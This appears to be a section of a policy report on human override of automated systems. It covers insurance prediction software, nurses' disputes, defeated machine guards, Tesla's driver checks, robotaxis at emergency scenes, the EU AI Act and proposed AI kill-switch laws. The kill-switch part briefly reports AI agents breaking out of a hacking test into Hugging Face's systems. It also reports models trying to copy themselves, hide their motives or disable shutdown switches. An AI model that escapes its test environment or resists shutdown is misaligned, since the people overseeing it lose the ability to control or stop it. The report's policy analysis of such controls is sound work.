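An employer could apply this by letting staff change a recommendation within a narrow range. That works if the model's errors are usually small, but it would have failed in Allegheny County, where the fault put some scores more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had no information about the pupils beyond what the model used, whereas a nurse can see the patient. A soft limit, which allows small changes without explanation and larger ones with a recorded reason, would suit the nurse better.

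### nH Predict

Some employers measure how far their staff depart from a recommendation, and may penalise them for it. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

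The claims about the program have different standing:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement | Allegation. UnitedHealth says that the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions |
| The program has a 90% error rate | Allegation, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed |
| naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline | Reported from naviHealth's internal documents |
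| Insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials that naviHealth had processed | Reported alongside the results of a federal investigation |

In February 2025, a judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families continue suing UnitedHealth for breach of contract and breach of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of all denials that were wrong. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 denials that nobody reviewed again. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials in general. But very sick people may be too weak to appeal, however good their case is. If the unappealed denials were anything like the appealed ones, the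 appeals process corrected few of the mistakes.

The target is more relevant to overrides. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, staff who approved a longer stay for one patient would have to shorten another's. Such a target also makes the evidence about the program unreliable, because staff who fear discipline will agree with its predictions and make it look accurate.

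A recommendation can pressure people to follow it even when there is no penalty for overriding it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to blame. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to it if things go wrong, but a judge who overrules the algorithm has to take the blame alone.

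### Nurses' disputes

Nurses object both to advice they feel unable to refuse and to systems that do not ask for their input. National Nurses United, a large US union, argues that AI tools produce false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and serve some groups of patients worse than others. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many members in the union's survey disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and summaries for the next shift. The survey does not establish who was right. Nurses who advise patients by phone at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente say that AI and workplace monitoring are making care worse (Johnson, 2026, *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient care worse*).

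Staffing software raises a different problem because its output takes effect unless somebody changes it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the scheduling system, and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. In this report's terms, she lacks both the means and the authority to intervene. She is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it is.

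Unions have begun to negotiate protections against AI. A 41-day strike in New York that began in January 2026 ended in a three-year contract with AI safeguards. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that Montefiore Medical Center later laid off 12 nurses who had prepared insurance paperwork, and that the union called this a breach of the contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and described the AI software as non-clinical. In Pittsburgh, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their own contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

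### California's laws and a veto

In September 2026, California strengthened clinicians' duty to use their own judgement but rejected a bill that would have protected them when they did. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) sets out the three measures that matter most here:

| Bill | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health facilities and doctors must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs care | Law from January 2027 |
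| SB 947 | An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone on software output alone, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence | Law from July 2027 |
| AB 2575 | Employers could not retaliate against workers for following or overruling clinical AI, and developers and hospitals could not escape liability by arguing that a clinician should have overruled it | Vetoed |

An earlier version of California's *AB 2575* (California State Assembly, 2026) also required health facilities to tell workers that they could override the system. The EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard the output, but this does not protect a worker from a manager who objects.

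Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the state's labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care, and that the bill's test, whether an employer had acted "solely based on" the override, was impractical. The first objection is reasonable, since a commissioner might have to decide whether an override was medically sound. A later bill could refer that question to a medical licensing board and leave the commissioner to decide whether the employer retaliated. The veto message did not discuss the separate rule on liability, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out.

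Without that rule, a manager may punish a nurse for overruling a correct recommendation, and a developer may argue in court that she should have overruled a wrong one. SB 947 helps her if the punishment rests only on a software score, but a manager could still comply with the bill by adding a critical review of her work.

### The case for limiting discretion

Some evidence supports employers and developers. Besides the bail results, Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overruled a hiring test made worse hires. In another study, by Abaluck and colleagues, most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Employers can also argue that fixed rules treat similar people alike, and that a patient's care should not depend on who is on shift.

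This evidence supports limiting some overrides, but not penalising individuals for how often they disagree with recommendations. The bail study had about 610 cases per judge, assigned almost at random, and its estimates were still too imprecise to measure any one judge's performance reliably. A hospital that ranks nurses by their overrides will usually have less data. Its most experienced nurses may also be assigned the sickest patients, which would give them more reason to depart from the advice.

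Employers can more safely look for types of override that many staff get wrong. For instance, a court might find that judges do badly when they jail low-risk defendants for having an out-of-state address, which the worse judges in the bail study weighted too heavily. The court could then require a second opinion in those cases and leave judges free to act on facts the algorithm does not have.

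## Controls that operators defeat and controls they are refused

People sometimes disable a safeguard that the developer or a regulator wants kept, as when a machinist disables the guard on a lathe. They also ask for controls that the developer will not give them. For example, a firefighter may have no way to move a driverless taxi that is blocking the fire station.

### Bypassed guards in German factories

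Many factory machines have *interlocked* guards, which are doors or covers that keep the machine from running while they are open. Germany's workplace accident insurers suspected that workers were disabling these guards on purpose. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes the insurers' attempt to find out how often this happened and why. They surveyed 940 people, most of them safety inspectors or company safety experts. On average, respondents estimated that 14% of protective devices in metalworking were permanently defeated and another 23% temporarily.

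The 37% total is an average of estimates, not a count, and people attending a safety course may have been thinking of the worst workshops. But the companies' own safety experts, who had some reason to play the problem down, still estimated nearly a third.

Inspectors also recorded 202 actual cases and asked the operators about them. About a quarter mentioned faster work, and many wanted a better view of what the machine was doing. Among the machines whose guards had been defeated for setting up or for automatic running, roughly 30% to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Users who switch off an AI agent's approval prompts may also be trying to save time, but they can usually still do the job with the prompts on.

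Operators rated the danger of a defeated guard at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The accident record suggests the inspectors were more accurate. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, although defeated guards may not have caused all of them.

In more than two thirds of the cases where somebody defeated a guard for one task, the guard stayed defeated after the machine went back to automatic running, even though nearly all of the guards would have been quick to restore. An override that ends by itself, like the one Herrmann proposed for truck drivers, would help here too.

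In the sample, 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, and about half carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. Old equipment clearly was not the main explanation. DGUV, the insurers' national association, quotes the project's head as saying that the great majority of the affected machines were recent and had the mark, which somewhat overstates the result.

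### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

A guard that is harder to defeat does not help a worker who can't do the job with it closed. ISO's standard for interlocked guards, ISO 14119, therefore deals with the motive as well as the opportunity. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that sells such equipment, describes a procedure with four steps. In outline, the manufacturer:

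1. follows the basic rules for choosing and fitting the interlock;
2. checks whether operators would still have a reason to defeat it;
3. removes or reduces that reason where possible;
4. makes the guard harder to defeat if a reason remains.

Suppose a worker needs to watch a cutting tool closely while adjusting it. The manufacturer could add a setting mode in which the machine moves with the door open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch. The worker then no longer needs to disable the guard, and the machine is less dangerous than it would be at full speed with the door open.

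The chapter on this subject was titled "Design to minimize defeat possibilities" in the 2013 edition and is titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" in the 2024 edition. The new title describes the procedure better, although the earlier edition already covered motivation.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has worked. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, respondents estimated that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier survey covered only metalworking and asked about protective devices, not machines. In the wood and metal industries, the newer estimate was 39.6%. Most respondents believed the problem had shrunk over the previous decade, but the two surveys do not confirm it.

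The newer survey does show that the motives persist. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people defeat guards. About half knew of a case in which a guard was defeated with a superior's knowledge, and 21% had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one.

DGUV also found that 36.8% of respondents from companies whose managers tolerated defeated guards reported an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. It attributes much of this difference to management's influence, which is plausible, but some respondents may have learned that a manager knew only because an accident was investigated. The managers' role matters because a worker who restores the guard and misses the production target may be the one who gets into trouble.

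### Tesla's checks on drivers

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to keep watching the road. The car monitors the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel and, in newer models, by using a cabin camera. It warns a driver who seems inattentive and eventually shuts Autopilot off. Some drivers defeat these checks, but the US regulator's main finding was that drivers could pass them without paying attention.

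NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. News reports often give that total, but it includes 165 crashes that were another vehicle's fault, 131 that NHTSA could not classify and 81 in which Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. The most serious group was the 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

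For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, well above the 2.7 seconds that drivers needed on average in takeover studies. But in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

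Another 111 crashes apparently involved an accidental override of the kind described earlier, which cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on. NHTSA examined 55 of these in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the override.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that could be used in many situations. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to adjust the car's position and then switching off the automatic steering. In the competing cars NHTSA tested, automatic steering paused and resumed by itself. Tesla's design gave drivers a reason not to steer, even though the company told them to stay involved.

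### The recall and the doubts about it

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States. Digital Dealer reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a voluntary recall. The remedy was a software update that:

- offered drivers a setting in which an accidental override also switches off the cruise control;
- checked attention more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway;
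- increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on;
- suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings;
- made the warnings larger and, in two models, moved them higher on the screen.

Tesla defended letting drivers decide when to use Autopilot, claiming that customers are "far safer by having the choice to decide" (EV inFocus, *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*). For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million without it. The comparison is weak because drivers use Autopilot largely on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Tesla's figures also mostly leave out crashes that did not set off an airbag or similar device, and only about 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag.

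In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and preliminary tests. It also notes that drivers had to opt into part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That part was the setting meant to stop the cruise control from staying on after an accidental override. A driver who did not know about the problem had little reason to look for the setting in a menu.

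NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that, with the cabin camera unable to see the driver, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

Koopman's criticism applies more to the optional setting than to the whole update. The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA had investigated, but determining whether such crashes became rarer would require the number of miles driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage and the number of warnings the cars had given.

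NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99%, had received the update by January 2026. This figure does not measure how many drivers paid attention afterwards.

Much of the dispute has since moved to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals but still requires the driver's constant attention. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes an investigation that NHTSA escalated in March 2026 and that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. It concerns nine crashes in which the software did not promptly alert drivers when fog or other conditions kept the cameras from detecting hazards. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

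In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transport secretary to act on Tesla drivers who sleep at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot show how common this is. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when the camera's view is obstructed, a condition the agency had begun to test in 2024.

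Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). But its chief executive, Elon Musk, weakened that message in December 2025 when he said that a new version would allow drivers to text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. A driver who hears Musk's statement could reasonably conclude that the checks are a formality.

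### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

In 2023, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. By August, the city's fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year in which the cars interfered with its work. Some cars had driven through warning tape into emergency scenes, and others had stopped in front of fire engines or blocked fire stations. In January, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses.

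A firefighter can direct a human driver by shouting or pointing. Fire and police officials wanted equivalent ways to stop a driverless car, move it out of the way and keep others from arriving. The police also had nobody to ticket, because California's rules on moving violations assumed that a car had a driver.

The companies gave responders phone numbers and training, and company staff could speak to them through the car. Waymo's cars also had ordinary steering wheels and pedals, but a responder could drive one only after Waymo's staff had unlocked it.

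A good argument for this arrangement is that a control any firefighter can use without permission might also be used by a thief, or by someone who wants to trap or frighten a passenger. In July 2023, protesters repeatedly disabled robotaxis in the city, which Waymo called vandalism. But a responder who has to phone first has to wait, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, objected that her crews had no time to look after the companies' cars during an emergency.

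Waymo and Cruise also pointed to their safety records, which they considered better than human drivers'. Those records don't address the fire department's complaint, because a car can delay an ambulance without hitting anyone.

Cruise and the city did not always agree on what had happened. On 14 August 2023, an ambulance crew was treating a pedestrian who later died. The fire department's report said that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance. Cruise replied, citing video from its cars' cameras, that one car had left promptly and that the ambulance had room to pass. The city was relying mainly on written reports by its crews.

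Four days before that incident, a state commission had allowed both companies to offer paid rides at any hour, despite the city's objections. On 17 August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency, and the California DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. Cruise lost its driverless permit in October, after one of its cars dragged the pedestrian described earlier.

### What California requires

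California settled much of the argument with a law, AB 1777, signed in September 2024 and in force since July 2026, and with the DMV's rules of April 2026. Police can now issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. AB 1777 set no fine for this, but the notices give the DMV a record on which to act. The other main measures correspond to what responders had asked for:

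| What responders wanted | What California requires | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who can act on the car at once | A dedicated phone line and a voice link in the car, with calls answered within 30 seconds | The person who answers may need much longer to move the car |
| A way to keep cars out of an area | The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official electronic message | At 25 mph, a car covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes |
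| A way to move a car by hand | Access for responders to a manual override | Some new cars have no steering wheel |

*Emergency geofencing*, which sends cars a message about an area, is probably the most useful measure because one dispatcher can redirect many cars without anyone at the scene having to deal with them. It is less helpful to a firefighter whose way is already blocked.

Manual driving may become harder to provide. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, which Tesla put into service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. If such a car stopped in front of a fire station and lost its connection to remote staff, a firefighter could not just get in and drive it away. Regulators would need to decide whether a control that someone has to fetch and plug in is good enough.

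The power cut that stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco in December 2025 came before these duties took effect, but it shows the kind of emergency in which companies will have to meet them. At a city hearing in early 2026, officials said that a dispatcher trying to reach Waymo had spent almost an hour on hold. A 30-second limit is easy to meet on an ordinary day, but if 100 calls arrive at once and ten people answer them, at three minutes per call, the last callers wait 27 minutes. Companies can therefore meet the limit in a rare mass failure only if they have extra staff available or their cars need less help.

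At the same hearing, officials complained that police and firefighters were having to act as roadside assistance by moving stalled Waymo cars themselves. Their earlier request was to be able to move a car in an emergency without taking over the company's job of collecting it. California could discourage companies from leaving that job to emergency crews by letting cities charge the companies for the crews' time.

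### Who pays, who benefits and who has the data

In each dispute, a control costs some people time or money while much of the benefit goes to others:

| Control | Who bears the cost | Who benefits | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guards | Workers who lose time or visibility, and employers who lose output | Workers, who are spared injuries, and their insurers | Employers and workers, who have reason to keep quiet |
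| Checks on Tesla drivers | Drivers, who are interrupted, and Tesla, whose product becomes less convenient | Drivers, passengers and other people on the road | Tesla, with gaps |
| Responders' control over robotaxis | The companies, through staffing and the risk of misuse | People who need an ambulance or fire engine | The companies, apart from responders' own reports |

Machinists have the most to gain from a safeguard but still defeat it, because it is certain to slow them down and an injury is only possible. Better design can remove much of this conflict between safety and speed. It can help less with drivers who want to sleep or look at a phone, because any effective check will interfere with what they want to do. Regulators have a stronger reason to require checks on drivers, because the people a car might hit did not agree to the risk.

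A robotaxi company decides how much control to give others over its cars, but when a car delays an ambulance, the harm falls on people outside the company. If the decision were left to the company, it would probably provide too few controls, even if its concern about misuse is sincere.

Control of crash data can also decide who pays damages. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla argued that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The company had said it did not have some of the key crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer.

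California's new reports cover cars that get stuck, which its old disengagement reports did not, and this should help with disputes like the one in San Francisco. It would be even more useful to publish how long responders waited for an answer and how long the car then took to move, and to check the company's figures against the city's dispatch records.

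## What AI law requires of override controls and how to test them

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include AI used in hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. An agent that organizes an inbox would usually not count as high-risk.

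### The five abilities in Article 14

The developer (the "provider", in the Act's terms) must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a recruiter oversees software that ranks job applicants:

| The overseer must be able to | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the software misreads foreign degrees | The screen shows only the top 20 applicants, so she never sees the ones it misread |
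| Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output | A notice reminds her that the ranking may be wrong | She reads the notice and follows the ranking anyway |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well | She is in a hurry and treats it as one |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews an applicant whom the software ranked last | Her manager asks why she ignored the software |
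| Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | She halts a batch of automatic rejections | Half the applicants have already received the email |

The developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 separately requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore covers the means, the authority and at least part of the ability to intervene.

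When a remote biometric identification system matches a person to a database entry, for example by scanning faces in a crowd, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. For other systems, Article 14 does not specify how many people must check a result.

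Article 14 is also much vaguer about stopping than the standard for emergency stops on factory machines. It sets no time limit for the halt and does not define a safe state. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and a developer that follows one the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to comply. But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline for the AI standards, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight.

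The delay was one of the European Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, Article 14 will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

### Abilities that people may lack

In *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025), the legal scholar Melanie Fink criticises Article 14 for assuming abilities that people often lack. Much of the evidence on takeovers and recommendations supports her, including the trial in which doctors trained in AI did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

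The second ability on the list, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest, because people can know about the bias and still show it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), also object that the Act places this duty mainly on developers, although the bias depends partly on working conditions. A recruiter who has 30 seconds for each applicant will rely on the ranking however well the developer designed the screen.

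A defender of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of several safeguards. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after developers have met the other requirements. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so if ordinary recruiters cannot catch the software's mistakes, the developer rather than the recruiters has arguably broken the law.

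This reply is persuasive only if somebody checks what the overseers can actually do. If a standard accepted a warning notice and a stop button as sufficient, Fink would be right. A standard could address her criticism by requiring developers to test the system with recruiters before selling it.

### Regulating the interface directly

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* proposes that lawmakers regulate the information and controls that AI agents give their users. Laws in several countries set a precedent by requiring marketing emails to include a one-click way to unsubscribe. Interface rules can also force changes to the agent itself, because a developer that must provide a working pause button has to build an agent that can pause.

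The proposal lists six features that a law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions;
- ways to interrupt the agent and take over from it;
- a watch mode, in which the user must supervise the agent on sensitive sites;
- rules that users write themselves, for instance about when the agent must ask;
- a memory that users can inspect and correct;
- a sandbox whose condition the user can see, including any sign that the agent's activity has leaked out of it.

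Most of these features make a product more pleasant to use, so developers have some reason to offer them even without a law. The case for a law is that a developer could later remove a feature under market pressure or because a version without it did better in a trial. Under the proposal, regulators would start with the features that developers have the least commercial incentive to offer. Many agents already display their reasoning, but few report the condition of their sandbox.

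That order of priorities makes sense, but nobody yet knows how best to measure a sandbox's condition, and an indicator that showed a broken sandbox as working would be worse than no indicator. The proposal also draws on European privacy law for lessons about interfaces that steer users into choices they did not intend. The consent banners that followed that law are a discouraging example, since many people click through them as they do approval prompts. The proposal sensibly calls for tests of how new rules affect users, and for national AI safety institutes and outside evaluators to check that required features work.

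### The AI Kill Switch Act

Article 14 gives the people overseeing a single AI system a way to stop it. The American dispute over "kill switches" is about stopping a frontier model, one of the most capable available, for all of its users at once.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised the bill publicly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

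Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

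- stop a model from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the model down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

A separate part of the bill would let DHS order a company to act after a *covered incident*. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and tell affected users where possible. It could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

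One weakness in the definition of a covered incident is that it sets no minimum harm for a "loss-of-control scenario", although unintended conduct counts only if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A model that pursued a goal its developer did not intend could therefore qualify even if it did little damage. Protection against excessive orders would then depend heavily on the requirement that orders be proportionate.

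Second, the definition excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of the agents' hacking skills. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define other "structured testing". A company could therefore argue that the bill would not cover the incident that prompted it.

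The third weakness is that the bill does not require anyone to test the switch before DHS orders a shutdown. It only requires DHS to verify afterward that the company has carried out the order. One kind of covered incident that allows DHS to order a shutdown is a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down, so the switch may already have failed before DHS can issue the order.

The U.S. House's official record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

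### California's order and the drafts that followed

On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. His executive order asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order did not require any company to install a kill switch. Newsom said the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

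The order went further than the federal bill on testing. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order asked for a switch and for an independent organisation to keep verifying that it works. Repeated checks matter because a switch that works now may fail after a later update.

The resulting report recommended that developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and that the state be able to order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, describes how such an order would work. The two proposals compare as follows:

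| | Federal bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could order a stop | After a covered incident has occurred | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| How far they could go | Action proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| How a company could object | Ask DHS to reconsider, or go to court | Ask a court to suspend the order, which takes effect at once |
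| Who would check the switch | DHS, after an order | The developer would demonstrate it in advance, within a wider system of independent testing |

California's version could prevent harm that the federal bill would only let officials respond to. It could also lead to more mistaken stops, because officials would be acting on a prediction. The recommendations address this by requiring the state to lift an order once the danger has passed and to investigate afterwards.

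Independent auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer pays them and can replace them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The article suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

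As of 2 December 2026, none of this was law. In late November, Newsom asked lawmakers to pass his administration's draft legislation within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. But the legislative session ended on 30 November, and unfinished bills do not carry over. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. A legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) thought a special session before then was unlikely.

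Newsom said four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, and he planned another order to let state agencies prepare before any of the bills pass. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) also quotes Becerra's promise to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

### The arguments against a kill switch

Critics of SB 1047 complained of technically infeasible requirements. This objection is weak for a model that runs only in the developer's own data centres, because a company that can charge for each request can also refuse it. The objection is much stronger for models that anyone can download, because the developer has no way to stop the copies, and a law requiring it to do so would in effect ban such models. The federal bill directs DHS to consider how companies make their models available when it updates the definitions of who and what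 the law covers.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises another technical doubt, that capable models may copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch to avoid being switched off. It reports that developers have already caught models trying all three. This is a reason not to rely on an untested switch, but a poor argument against having one, since a developer without a switch would be no better placed to stop a model that resisted.

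A shutdown would also harm businesses that had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the risk for companies whose operations depend on a model. If a hospital uses one to sort incoming messages, it may no longer have enough staff to handle them when the model suddenly stops. The bill's option of moving users to an earlier model would help if the developer keeps one running.

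Supporters argue that shutdown controls are good for business. A statement in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those who cannot. This is plausible for controls that let customers stop their own agents. But few customers would pay extra for a switch that lets the developer or the government turn off the product for everyone, so the market is less likely to supply one.

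The political obstacles are considerable. President Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation, and a federal law would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. In California, the governor and the legislature broadly agree, but Wiblin, who supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks companies might challenge it in court. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation, but that doesn't amount to endorsing the shutdown power.

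### The capacity to stop and the power to order it

The kill-switch proposals combine a technical capacity to stop a system with a legal power to make someone use it. A company may have a working switch that no official can order it to use, and an official's order achieves nothing if the model is running on computers the company does not control.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable stop. This suggests that if a law granted only the power to order a stop, the order often couldn't be carried out. But the figure probably overstates how many AI systems lack a stop, because a system halted in time may never cause a recorded incident.

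A government can also get AI models shut down without a kill-switch law. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable models for everyone. Export controls normally restrict who may receive a technology, so disabling models for every customer goes well beyond their purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to suspend particular accounts, which could make such a response narrower if the company can tell which accounts an order covers.

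The episode weakens the argument that refusing to pass a kill-switch law would prevent the government from shutting down AI systems. Without one, officials might use laws written for other purposes. The main US export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court, whereas both kill-switch proposals set out how a company could object. A company worried about arbitrary shutdowns may therefore be better off with a dedicated law.

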